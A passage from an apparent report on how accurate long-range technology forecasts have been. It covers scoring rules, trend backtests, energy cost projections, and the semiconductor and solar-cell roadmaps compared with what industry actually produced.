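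The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten assessing each one. A technology counted as available if a complete system anywhere in the developed world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

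Information technology again did best. Statements about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Within the second group, statements about weapons aimed at a visible target scored only 0.50.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that judges had to guess what vague sentences from the 1990s meant, and that the study ignored technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them. A third weakness is that they removed the forecasters' qualifications, so "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". This can make a cautious forecaster look wrong, but it can also give full credit to someone who committed to very little.

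They also describe a small study with a similar result, by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981, a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20.

### How much the rules can explain

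The two kinds of scoring can give different results for the same forecast. If a forecast made in 1990 predicts a technology for 2010, it counts as correct under the 30% rule if the technology arrives between 2004 and 2016, whereas the military study's only test was whether the technology was available by 2010.

| What happened | Window of ±30% | Available by 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event came in 1998 | Miss | Hit |
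| The event came in 2009 | Hit | Hit |
| The event came in 2015 | Hit | Miss |
| A system passed its tests in 2009, but general use came in 2019 | Miss, if the forecast was about general use | Hit |

The success rate in Mullins's data changes with the scoring rule. Excluding 12 extreme errors, the sample had 423 forecasts, of which 152 (36%) fell inside the window. A judge who ignored dates would have counted 236 (56%) as correct, because those events had happened at some time. Counting only events that happened by the forecast date, however early, would have given around 30%, because about half of the 236 were late.

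This suggests the deadline alone doesn't explain the high score in the military study. A more likely cause is the lenient definition of success, which counts a tested system even if no army has bought it. The choice of statements probably matters too, since writers on near-future warfare in the 1990s often described projects that laboratories had already started.

The measured accuracy of the same 81 statements, scored by the same judges, depends on the scoring rule. The average score is 76%. Counting every statement with a score of at least 0.5 as correct gives 81%, and requiring more than 0.5 gives 73%. Kott and Perconti also got 89% by counting a statement as correct if it had pointed to a direction in which research was still active and making progress. Under this last rule, a forecast can count as correct even if the technology it predicted never arrives.

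The width of the tolerance window has a similar effect. On Mullins's assumptions, a random guess succeeds 8% of the time with a 10% tolerance, 21% with a 30% tolerance and 33% with a 50% tolerance. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a random guess would succeed under the same rule.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the follow-up study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little about this from the follow-up or the earlier studies. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons, several of which apply directly to the figures above.

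Many old forecasts are too vague to check. The RAND experts of 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can say which year that came true. They also expected a lightweight rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's analysts supposed that they must have misunderstood this forecast, because soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. The 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check, though, if nobody has kept the right statistics.

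Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their success rates alone don't show whether they were overconfident. A forecaster who was right half the time was badly overconfident if they claimed 90% certainty, but perfectly calibrated if they claimed 50%. Mullins's rules counted any stated chance of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, so someone who correctly gave 100 events a 60% chance each would have been marked wrong on about 40 of them.

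The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. A forecaster can achieve any hit rate by choosing easy enough questions, so the difference between a score of 76% in one study and 14% in another may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the skill of the forecasters. A poll of educated people taken at the time would have shown how hard the questions were, but such polls are rare. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess baselines in the Tauri Group and Bryce studies convincing.

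He gives three other reasons. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their work. None of the studies was a controlled experiment, so a difference between methods may be due to the people, documents or subjects involved, as in the RAND survey. And old forecasts may be too unlike the ones readers care about today to be relevant.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoid most of these faults, because participants gave probabilities on precise questions. But most questions in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of only one to six months. An earlier Tetlock study included questions up to 25 years ahead, though his 2005 book could report mainly on those of three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance at five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from others' descriptions of the study.

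These objections weaken the absolute hit rates most. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the same judges applied the same rule throughout. The best-supported comparison is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. This held in Albright's panel and in the military study, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots but couldn't explain why. The difference could partly reflect wording, because "pervasive business use of computers" is an easier target than a weapon with stated capabilities.

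### Testing a trend against its own past

Price forecasts avoid some of these difficulties, because a price is a number and a fixed rule can generate the forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) backtested such a rule. At each past date in a series, they used only the data available then to forecast later costs, and then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

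Their model is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, a technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock. A negative μ means that the technology is getting cheaper. This is called a random walk with drift. In a conventional trend line, a bad year has no effect on later years, because the cost is expected to return to the line. In a random walk the shock stays, and progress continues from the new level.

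To forecast τ years ahead, the method takes the average change over the last m years and extends it from today's cost. The error then has two causes. New shocks accumulate over the coming years, and the estimate of the drift is itself wrong by some amount, which matters more the further it is extended. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock (its standard deviation), the expected squared error is

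K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from the shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data series, and at longer horizons most of the error comes from misjudging the drift. The fraction before the bracket accounts for estimating K from a short series.

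The square root of this expression gives the typical error. The table shows it as a multiple of K.

| Horizon | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

A forecast 20 years ahead has more than twice the error when it is based on five years of history instead of 33. The trend for a new technology is therefore much less certain than the trend for an old one, even if the new technology's recent progress looks just as smooth.

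Farmer and Lafond collected cost series for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. This seems to be because shocks are correlated across years, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Once they added this correlation to the model, with a single value for all technologies, it matched the errors at nearly every horizon.

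Their example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the logarithm of the price drifts by −0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of standard deviation 0.15. By 2030, 17 years later, the logarithm should fall by 1.7, so the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The error term τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8, and the correlation between shocks raises it to about 47. The forecast error in the logarithm therefore has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √47, or 1.03, which gives the price about a two-in-three chance of lying between $0.05 and $0.42.

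The model also puts the chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, since that would need an error of 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. Without the correlation, the chance would be less than 2%. A forecaster who treats the years as independent gets almost the same central estimate but is far too confident in it.

Roadmaps often state a level and a date, so it helps to convert these errors into years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. On their fitted line, the size of the shocks (K) is roughly 0.8 to 1 times the yearly improvement (drift) for technologies with a drift between 0.1 and 0.5. It is therefore not much easier to predict when a fast-improving technology will reach a given level than when a slow one will. With 16 years of data and correlated shocks, a forecast ten years ahead would typically be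 off by about five years of progress in either direction.

By this rough estimate, a sound trend forecast would land inside the 30% rule's window a little under 40% of the time at five years, about 45% at ten and slightly over 50% at 20, because the window widens at least as fast as the errors do. So a hit rate near 40% at short horizons isn't evidence of poor forecasting. But accumulated noise can't explain a fall to 14% beyond ten years. Those forecasts must have had some other problem, such as predicting events that nobody had good reason to expect.

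The backtest has its own bias, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving and dropped the 13 that weren't, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Many of the remaining series cover industrial chemicals and end in the early 1970s. All of them measure cost, so the results may not apply to performance.

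A second method, Wright's law, relates cost to experience instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage for every doubling of cumulative production. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law and the time-based law usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. If both predict the same price for 2035, their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

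### Experts and models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested earlier expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, along with forecasts from simple models, against the costs observed in 2019. They generated the model forecasts from the same period as the expert ones, using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

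Published projections for renewable energy show the same bias on a larger scale. *Are we too pessimistic?*, a study reported by pv magazine, compared 150 scenarios from 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs with actual prices. Prices had already reached the level that about half of the projections gave for 2050. Battery prices fell from $450 per kilowatt-hour to about $175 by 2020, while the most optimistic projections for that year were around $250.

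The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's cost projections for large solar plants show how much a forecaster may have to revise. In 2015 the laboratory expected the plants to cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, but its 2024 report lowered that to $700. The same study gives an actual 2023 cost of about $500, although that seems to be a worldwide figure and American plants are generally more expensive.

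As pv magazine notes, long-range projections of solar prices tend to flatten out. Forecasters expected the decline to slow, but it didn't. Some errors had causes other than excessive caution. A few studies tracked the fall in prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the sharp drop that followed when the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, collapsed.

### Which way the errors run

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins's follow-up reached the same conclusion for longer horizons. But the follow-up's timing analysis left out events that hadn't happened, as an average slip ratio does, and these were 187 of the 423.

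If the 236 dated events split evenly, about 118 came early or on time, and the other 305, or 72%, were late or hadn't happened. Some of those 305 can't be late, such as a forecast that a share or growth rate would have a certain value in a given year. But a named invention that still hasn't appeared years after its predicted date is the most extreme kind of delay. The pattern is clearest in the expert forecasts, where the 19 events that happened came six years earlier than predicted on average, while 39 others hadn't happened. Averaging only the 19 would make the experts look too pessimistic.

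For steady trends, the direction of forecast errors depends on how the forecast is made. Mechanical extrapolation in Farmer and Lafond's backtest had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than predicted. The large underestimates of progress came mainly from people who expected a trend to weaken, as with solar panels and batteries.

Those technologies may also have attracted attention because they did so well. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In 1960 a forecaster would have had little basis for predicting that solar power would become much cheaper and nuclear power would not, since both were new and had only a few years of price data.

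## The semiconductor roadmap, edition by edition

The American chip industry drew up its first common roadmap at a workshop in November 1992, and chip makers have published new editions ever since. Each edition is mostly tables, with a row for each property of a chip and a column for each year, so readers can compare an old edition with a newer one and with the chips that companies later sold. Some rows in the 1994 edition turned out far too cautious and others far too optimistic, although they were all reviewed at the same meeting.

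### How an edition was made

The roadmap grew out of a trade fight. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92% of the DRAM chips (the standard kind of computer memory) sold in the United States, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023), an essay by the chairman of the present roadmap. In 1987 the US government and 14 companies founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, to win the lead back. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the planning that followed. In April 1991 nearly 100 people drafted MicroTech 2000, a plan to make chips with features of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts at the time. The industry generally thought this possible but wasn't sure it would be profitable.

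Gordon Moore of Intel then led the effort to broaden that plan. About 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992 and set out what the industry would need for each generation of chips up to 2007. In a 2001 talk that appears in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments called this first edition "pretty rushed" by later standards. Further American editions came out in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it in 2016.

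By 2001, 839 experts in 12 international working groups were filling in the roadmap's tables. They started from a table that set feature size, clock speed, supply voltage and similar properties for each year. The groups for lithography, wiring, testing and other specialities then worked out what their fields would have to deliver. A new edition appeared in odd years and an update in even years. The updates could be large. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) says the 2002 update revised over 100 tables.

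A white cell meant that a solution was in place, a yellow cell that engineers knew of one and were developing it, and a red cell that nobody knew how to meet the requirement. Engineers called a red cell a "red brick". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) also defines a red brick as anything that needs billions of dollars of research. Kahng chaired the working group on chip design.

A column in which many rows turned red was a "red brick wall". According to Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, the wall for several important properties appeared to be six to nine years away in 1999 and four to six years away in 2001, so its expected date had hardly changed. Doering told Design & Reuse in 2001 that the industry had solved a few of the red problems from 1999, that most remained, and that the working groups had pushed some of them back by a year or more.

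The organisers never quite settled whether the numbers were targets or forecasts. Kahng's overview lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the roadmap's tensions. The foreword to the 2003 edition describes the document as predicting the main trends, and a few paragraphs later as "a reference of requirements". Kahng also admitted that if the industry needed something by a certain year, the table might deliberately list it a year earlier, to be safe. Suppliers might ignore a requirement they thought premature or too expensive.

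*2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) explains that the working groups assumed the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by 25% a year, then asked what that would require. Each cell in the roadmap's tables was therefore a forecast conditional on that assumption. The cell's colour was the closest thing to a probability, and people can easily lose it when they copy the number into a chart.

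### Feature size

The pace of change in most other rows depends on the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the most tightly packed layer of the chip. Each new generation, or node, multiplies the half-pitch by about 0.7, which roughly halves the area of a transistor because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

The 1994 edition allowed three years for each generation. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep up even that pace for another 15 years, but Spencer and Seidel recount that the participants left out a slowdown because they could not agree on how much slower progress would become. The industry actually needed only two years per generation, so later editions moved the dates earlier.

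| Half-pitch | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 | already reached |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nanometres | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 nanometres | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 |

The 130-nanometre generation arrived in 2001, three years earlier than the 1994 edition had projected. MicroTech 2000, which the industry had considered ambitious, came closer with its target of 120 nanometres in 2000. The more cautious 1992 roadmap had put that size in 2004.

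The 1999 and 2001 editions both scheduled a near-term return to the three-year cycle. Kahng's overview repeats this forecast and adds, "but….so we have said before". The forecast eventually came true. Gargini puts the most advanced production in 2023 at a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres. Shrinking from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 12 in 2023 takes 6.7 generations, each reducing the half-pitch to 0.7 of its previous value, so a generation took 3.3 years on average.

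The old schedules therefore look more accurate over a longer period than they did after seven years. The 2001 edition ended with 22 nanometres in 2016, and at the same rate it would have reached 12 in 2021. The 1994 edition ended with 70 nanometres in 2010, and would have reached 12 in about 2025. Neither group published those extensions, but both would have been within about two years of the actual date, because a period of unexpectedly fast progress and a period of unexpectedly slow progress roughly cancelled out.

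This comparison only works with the half-pitch, because companies no longer name their processes after it. In 2023 they were advertising 5, 3 and soon 2 nanometres, while the tightest half-pitch was about 12. Gargini says the popular "28 nm" process is closer to 45, or even larger, and he blames companies for choosing whatever definition flattered them. On the 2001 schedule, a process with a 3-nanometre half-pitch would be due in about 2033. A grader who went by the label would conclude that the industry was ten years early, when it was about two years late by the original definition.

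### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed determines how many basic steps it can take per second. The 1994 edition projected that clock speeds would rise from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 500 in 2001 and 1,000 (1 gigahertz, or GHz) in 2007, according to a table reproduced in Ho's *Material Issues and Impact on Reliability of Cu/Low k Interconnects* (2002). Processors passed 1 GHz in 2000. The working groups responded by projecting much faster growth, and the 2001 edition showed speeds rising from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016.

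The 2003 edition went further still, ending at 53.2 GHz in 2018. STRJ's *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成 16 年度報告* (2004), the annual report of the Japanese roadmap committee, preserves its figures. The table below compares both editions with IBM server and mainframe processors, which had some of the fastest clocks on sale and were faster than ordinary desktop chips. The last column gives the pace multiplier for the 2001 edition, counted in doublings from that edition's starting value of 1.7 GHz.

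| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Processor on sale | Pace multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz (POWER6) | 0.74 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 5.2 GHz (z196) | 0.59 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 5.5 GHz (zEC12) | 0.48 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 5.0 GHz (z13) | 0.38 |

In 2007 the shortfall looked modest. Someone who assumed the multiplier would stay at 0.74 would have expected about 14 GHz in 2016, nearly three times the real figure. A pace multiplier measured early in a schedule is a poor guide if progress is running into a limit. Converting pace to dates works for a steady delay, but it fails completely here because a clock speed that has stopped rising at 5 GHz never reaches 28.8 GHz.

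The working group was late to revise its clock-speed forecast. The 2005 edition still projected growth of about 17% a year through 2022. In 2007 the group restarted the forecast from 4.7 GHz and cut growth to about 8% a year, and by 2011 the projected rate was down to about 4%. The 2007 correction was still too small, since 8% a year from 4.7 GHz gives 9.4 GHz in 2016.

### Why the clocks stopped

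Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy. The power this takes is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the amount of charge that the circuit has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor has a remarkable side effect if the voltage shrinks along with it. With every dimension and the voltage multiplied by 0.7, and the clock running 1.43 times as fast, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times the area, so the chip gets no hotter.

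Real chips departed from this recipe. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition System Drivers* (ITRS, 2011) reports that, historically, voltage fell to only 0.85 of its previous value in each generation, while the clock doubled. Power per unit of area therefore rises each generation by a factor of 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 / 0.49, or about 2.1. After four generations, each square centimetre would give off about 18 times as much heat.

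Designers couldn't just lower the voltage faster. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. But a transistor is never completely off, and the current that leaks through it rises exponentially as the threshold falls. In the 2001 tables, supply voltage was to fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 by 2016, while the allowed leakage for fast transistors was to rise a thousandfold.

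Current also leaked through the gate. A thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the rest of the transistor, and this layer had to become thinner as transistors shrank. Doering described an experimental Intel transistor in which it was 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms. Electrons can tunnel through a barrier that thin.

Processors reached the power limit with Intel's Prescott, which Gargini dates to 2003 and which used 115 to 130 watts. Cooling a chip that uses much more power is too expensive for an ordinary computer. Later editions of the ITRS keep processor power flat at about 120 watts.

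None of this surprised engineers, since Dennard's 1974 paper had already noted that leakage does not scale in the desired way. According to a calculation in the 2001 edition, reported by Allan and colleagues, processors that kept using existing designs would exceed the power limits of their packages by more than 25 times by 2016. Yet the clock row in the same edition rose to 28.8 GHz. The working groups treated the excess power as a problem for designers to solve.

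They had also already given up on doubling the clock every generation, for circuit design reasons. Each past doubling had combined a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors with another 1.4 from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that fewer logic gates had to switch within each clock tick. Very short ticks are hard to generate and each extra step adds overhead, so the second source was nearly exhausted and only faster transistors remained. In 2007 they added a limit on total power to their stated reasons, several years after processors had hit it.

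### Nickel's question

Sebastian Nickel came across these revisions while studying the episode for AI forecasters. The 2007 edition had cut the projections for clock speed, made those for supply voltage much more pessimistic, and named the power limit for the first time. Puzzled, he wrote to several industry insiders to ask whether the industry had failed to foresee the problem in earlier editions, or had kept aggressive targets until it had to admit it couldn't meet them.

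Most respondents explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question itself, but he wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He said that predicting the future is difficult and that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost. He added that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

Dennard's answer makes sense for someone deciding what to build. Preparing for a target that the industry then misses wastes some money, but a company that doesn't prepare may lose its business if its competitors succeed. It can therefore be rational to plan for a target with a one-in-three chance. Nickel also recognised that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. But someone who wants to know how fast computers will be in 2016 needs the probability, which the table doesn't contain. Nickel's project paused before he could get a clearer answer.

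The row is hard to read as purely a target, though. The 2003 edition raised the figure for 2016 from 28.8 to 39.7 GHz at about the time real clock speeds stalled. Kahng described padding of a year or so, which cannot explain a gap that grew to a factor of six. Some of the people filling in the row must have believed the trend would continue, or at least had no agreed reason to project a lower one.

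### Insulators

Signals on a chip travel through metal wires, and the insulation between the wires slows the signals down. An insulator with a lower dielectric constant, k, reduces the capacitance between neighbouring wires and therefore the delay. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, and empty space has a k of 1. As wires moved closer together, the industry wanted both a better conductor and a better insulator. Copper began replacing aluminium in 1998, but replacing the insulator took much longer.

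| Year | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 2.7–3.5 | 3.0–3.6 | |
| 2004 | below 2 | 2.2–2.7 | | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2007 | 1–2 | | | 2.7–3.0 |

The later columns give an effective value, which includes the harder protective layers around the insulator and is slightly higher than the material's own value. This difference accounts for only part of the slippage. The 2003 edition alone moved the values back by about three years, and STRJ noted that 2004 was the first year in ten in which nobody had to change them.

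The chemistry was the obstacle, because the surest way to lower k is to fill a material with tiny holes, which make it soft. *Advanced Interconnects* (Baklanov, Adelmann and colleagues, 2014) describes how porous insulators cracked in the factory, peeled away from the metal and degraded under the plasma and chemicals of later steps. A material could have the right k in the laboratory and still be useless if it couldn't survive the rest of manufacturing. This is a common way for a single number in a roadmap to mislead, since the number describes one property and the product needs several at once.

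The Japanese committee credited the calmer year of 2004 partly to a change of method. In 2003 the working group had set its values by combining a calculation of what the chip would need for signal delays to fall by 30% with each generation and a calculation of what insulation made from realistically obtainable materials could deliver, adding up the effect of each layer. In 2004 the progress of the new materials matched those values well.

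Faster progress elsewhere made this row look worse. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Interconnect Summary* (2013) points out that a new insulator takes about the same number of years to develop however quickly the rest of the chip advances. An insulator that takes 12 years, for example, is ready after four generations if each lasts three years, but after six if each lasts two. A milestone can therefore fall behind a linked one even if it takes no longer than its developers expected. The same document concludes that for insulators this is "the end of materials solutions and the beginning of architecture solutions", meaning air gaps between the wires.

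With the insulators included, the 1994 edition has errors in both directions:

| Line in the 1994 edition | Year given | Actual year | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock of 1 GHz | 2007 | 2000 | 0.46 |
| Half-pitch of 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 | 0.7 |
| Insulator with k of 2.9 | 1998 | about 2004 | 2.5 |
| Insulator with k of 2.3 | 2001 | after 2014 | above 2.9 |

The two early lines continued a trend by improving a process that factories already used, while the two late ones needed a new material. Averaging all four would give a moderate delay, which none of them had.

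### A late machine and an abandoned wafer

Lithography, the printing of patterns on a chip with light, shows the same difference between extending an old method and introducing a new one. When Doering joined Texas Instruments, engineers were predicting that optical lithography would stop working at feature sizes of about one micrometre. By 2001 it was printing features a tenth of that size. In 1987 SEMATECH's planners had considered X-rays for the 0.35-micrometre generation, but the industry used optical lithography for that too, though it didn't decide to do so until 1994.

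The intended successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer lines because its wavelength is much shorter. In 2001 Doering thought a commercial system might exist by 2008 or earlier. Gargini says EUV entered manufacturing in 2017. If Doering's date counts as a forecast, the slip ratio is 16/7, or 2.3. Feature sizes kept shrinking in the meantime because engineers found ways to expose a chip more than once with the old light source. The forecasts put both the end of the old method and the arrival of the new one too early, and these errors largely offset each other in the row for feature size.

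Manufacturers cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, and a larger wafer yields more chips for each pass through the factory. The 1992 edition listed wafers of up to 400 millimetres from 1998, but the industry never adopted that size. The 1994 edition replaced it with 300 millimetres for the generations it dated to 2001 and 2004. Companies built factories for 300-millimetre wafers in 2002 and 2003, at a cost of more than two to three billion dollars each.

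The next step was to be 450-millimetre wafers, with 2.25 times the area of 300-millimetre ones. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they were aiming for 2012, but their joint development programme ended in the 2010s without a production factory. The obstacle was economic rather than physical. Equipment makers would have had to pay for a complete new set of machines that only a few customers could afford, and the existing size worked well enough.

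### How chips improved anyway

Processors kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because the goal of cheaper computing never depended on clock speed alone. From 2005 designers put several processing cores on one chip. The 2011 edition explains that this saves power, because two cores that each run at half the speed and half the voltage can do the same work as one and together use a quarter of the switching power. Allan and colleagues had already discussed such designs in the early 2002 article that gave the 28.8 GHz figure.

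New materials and shapes dealt with part of the leakage. Manufacturers stretched the silicon crystal so that current flowed more easily (2003), replaced the silicon dioxide in the gate with an insulator that could be physically thicker (2007), and wrapped the gate around a raised fin of silicon (2011). The new gate insulator is a success for the roadmap, because Kahng's overview put its use in high-performance chips in "2007 or beyond".

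These substitutes did not restore everything, since many tasks can't be split among cores. Gargini writes that performance kept growing after 2005, but more slowly than it had historically, until specialised chips such as graphics processors brought the rate back up. He also drops "Faster" from the industry's old motto, "Smaller, Faster, Cheaper", because shrinking a transistor no longer made the processor faster.

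Whether the roadmap was right depends on the level of detail. Its broad prediction that chips would become denser and cheaper held for decades, but its prediction that they would run at 20 GHz proved wrong within a few years. A story about 2013 based on the 2001 tables would have described very fast single processors and missed the parallel machines that people actually had to learn to program.

### Did the roadmap cause what it predicted?

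A roadmap may be accurate because everyone follows it. If the maker of lithography machines, the chemical supplier and the chip designer all prepare for a new generation of chips in 2004, it can arrive that year. If one of them expects it in 2007, the others have little reason to be ready sooner. On this view, Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, which companies fulfilled by planning around the roadmap.

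There is good evidence that people used the document in this way. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government consulted it when setting priorities for research funding, that SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and that many organisations based their own development plans on it. Gargini credits the international edition with synchronising research around the world for the first time. He says copper wiring and the new transistors entered production as the roadmap had scheduled. He chairs the organisation that publishes it, so he is not a neutral judge, but the dates for copper and the gate insulator match his account.

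The timing of the acceleration fits less well. If companies had followed the plan, a generation would have taken three years in the late 1990s, but it took two. Gargini's own history includes another cause. In 1989, three years before the Texas workshop, Intel decided to move to a two-year cycle to catch up with its Japanese competitors. The roadmap may still have contributed to the race by giving companies an official date to beat. Kahng's padding would have had a similar effect.

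The trend also began before the roadmap. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's productivity growth at 25 to 30% a year for nearly three decades, most of them before a common roadmap existed. Nobody can measure how much the roadmap added, because there was no second chip industry without one to compare against.

The insulators are the closest thing to a test of what coordination could do. They had the same committees, published targets and waiting customers, but they came years late. Coordination could bring money and people to a problem at the right time, which probably helped a good deal where several solutions were within reach, but it couldn't make a porous material strong. An industry without a shared plan might do worse than the chip makers did on feature size, but there is no reason to expect it to do better on the rows marked red.

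## Solar-cell and data-storage roadmaps compared with products

The chip roadmap is hard to use as evidence about forecasting, because the firms that wrote it also worked to make it come true. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV), published by solar-cell makers, is closer to an opinion poll. Contributors state what they expect over the next ten years, and each firm then chooses its own technology. The makers of disks, flash memory and tape also have roadmaps, and anyone can check the capacities in them against products on sale.

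### A roadmap built from questionnaires

The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* has come out every year since 2010. VDMA, a German engineering association, surveys companies along the supply chain, from silicon producers to makers of finished panels, and plots the median answer for each year. The 17th edition (VDMA, 2026) had 38 contributors. Its stated aims are to inform suppliers and customers about coming trends and to formulate requirements, so it mixes forecasts with targets, as the chip roadmap did.

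A median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. If the median line for a technology is at 15%, everyone may have answered 15%, or half may have answered 2% and the other half 28%.

In *Historical market projections and the future of silicon solar cells*, Vicari Stefani, Kim and colleagues compared the roadmap's 2012 to 2023 editions with what manufacturers later made. They took the actual market shares from the same editions, each of which estimates the previous year's shares. Predictions for the next year or two were mostly good. Longer-range predictions erred in both directions, some by very large amounts.

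| Line | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multicrystalline-type wafers | About 45% of the market in 2022 (2018 edition) | About 3% |
| PERC cells | About 40% in 2020 (2013–14 editions) | Over 80% |
| Heterojunction cells | 15% in 2023 (2015 edition) | Under 5% |
| Tandem cells | Up to 6% by about 2023 | No significant sales |

### Designs that spread faster than expected

Until the late 2010s, most solar cells had aluminium across their whole back surface. Where metal touches silicon, many of the charges freed by sunlight recombine before they can flow out as current. A passivated emitter and rear cell (PERC) has an insulating layer over most of the back, and the metal touches the silicon only through small openings. A laboratory PERC cell had already reached 25% efficiency in 1999, while the record for the aluminium design, set in 2017, is 20.3%.

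In the roadmap's 2013 to 2020 editions, contributors expected PERC to level off at roughly 40 to 70% of the market, but its share rose from about 35% in 2018 to over 80% in 2021. PERC production adds only two steps to the older process, one to add the insulating layer and one to open it for the contacts. A thin aluminium-oxide coating had solved the main technical problem, and equipment makers quickly developed fast machines for both steps. Many manufacturers built new production lines instead of upgrading old ones, so they mainly reused their knowledge of the process.

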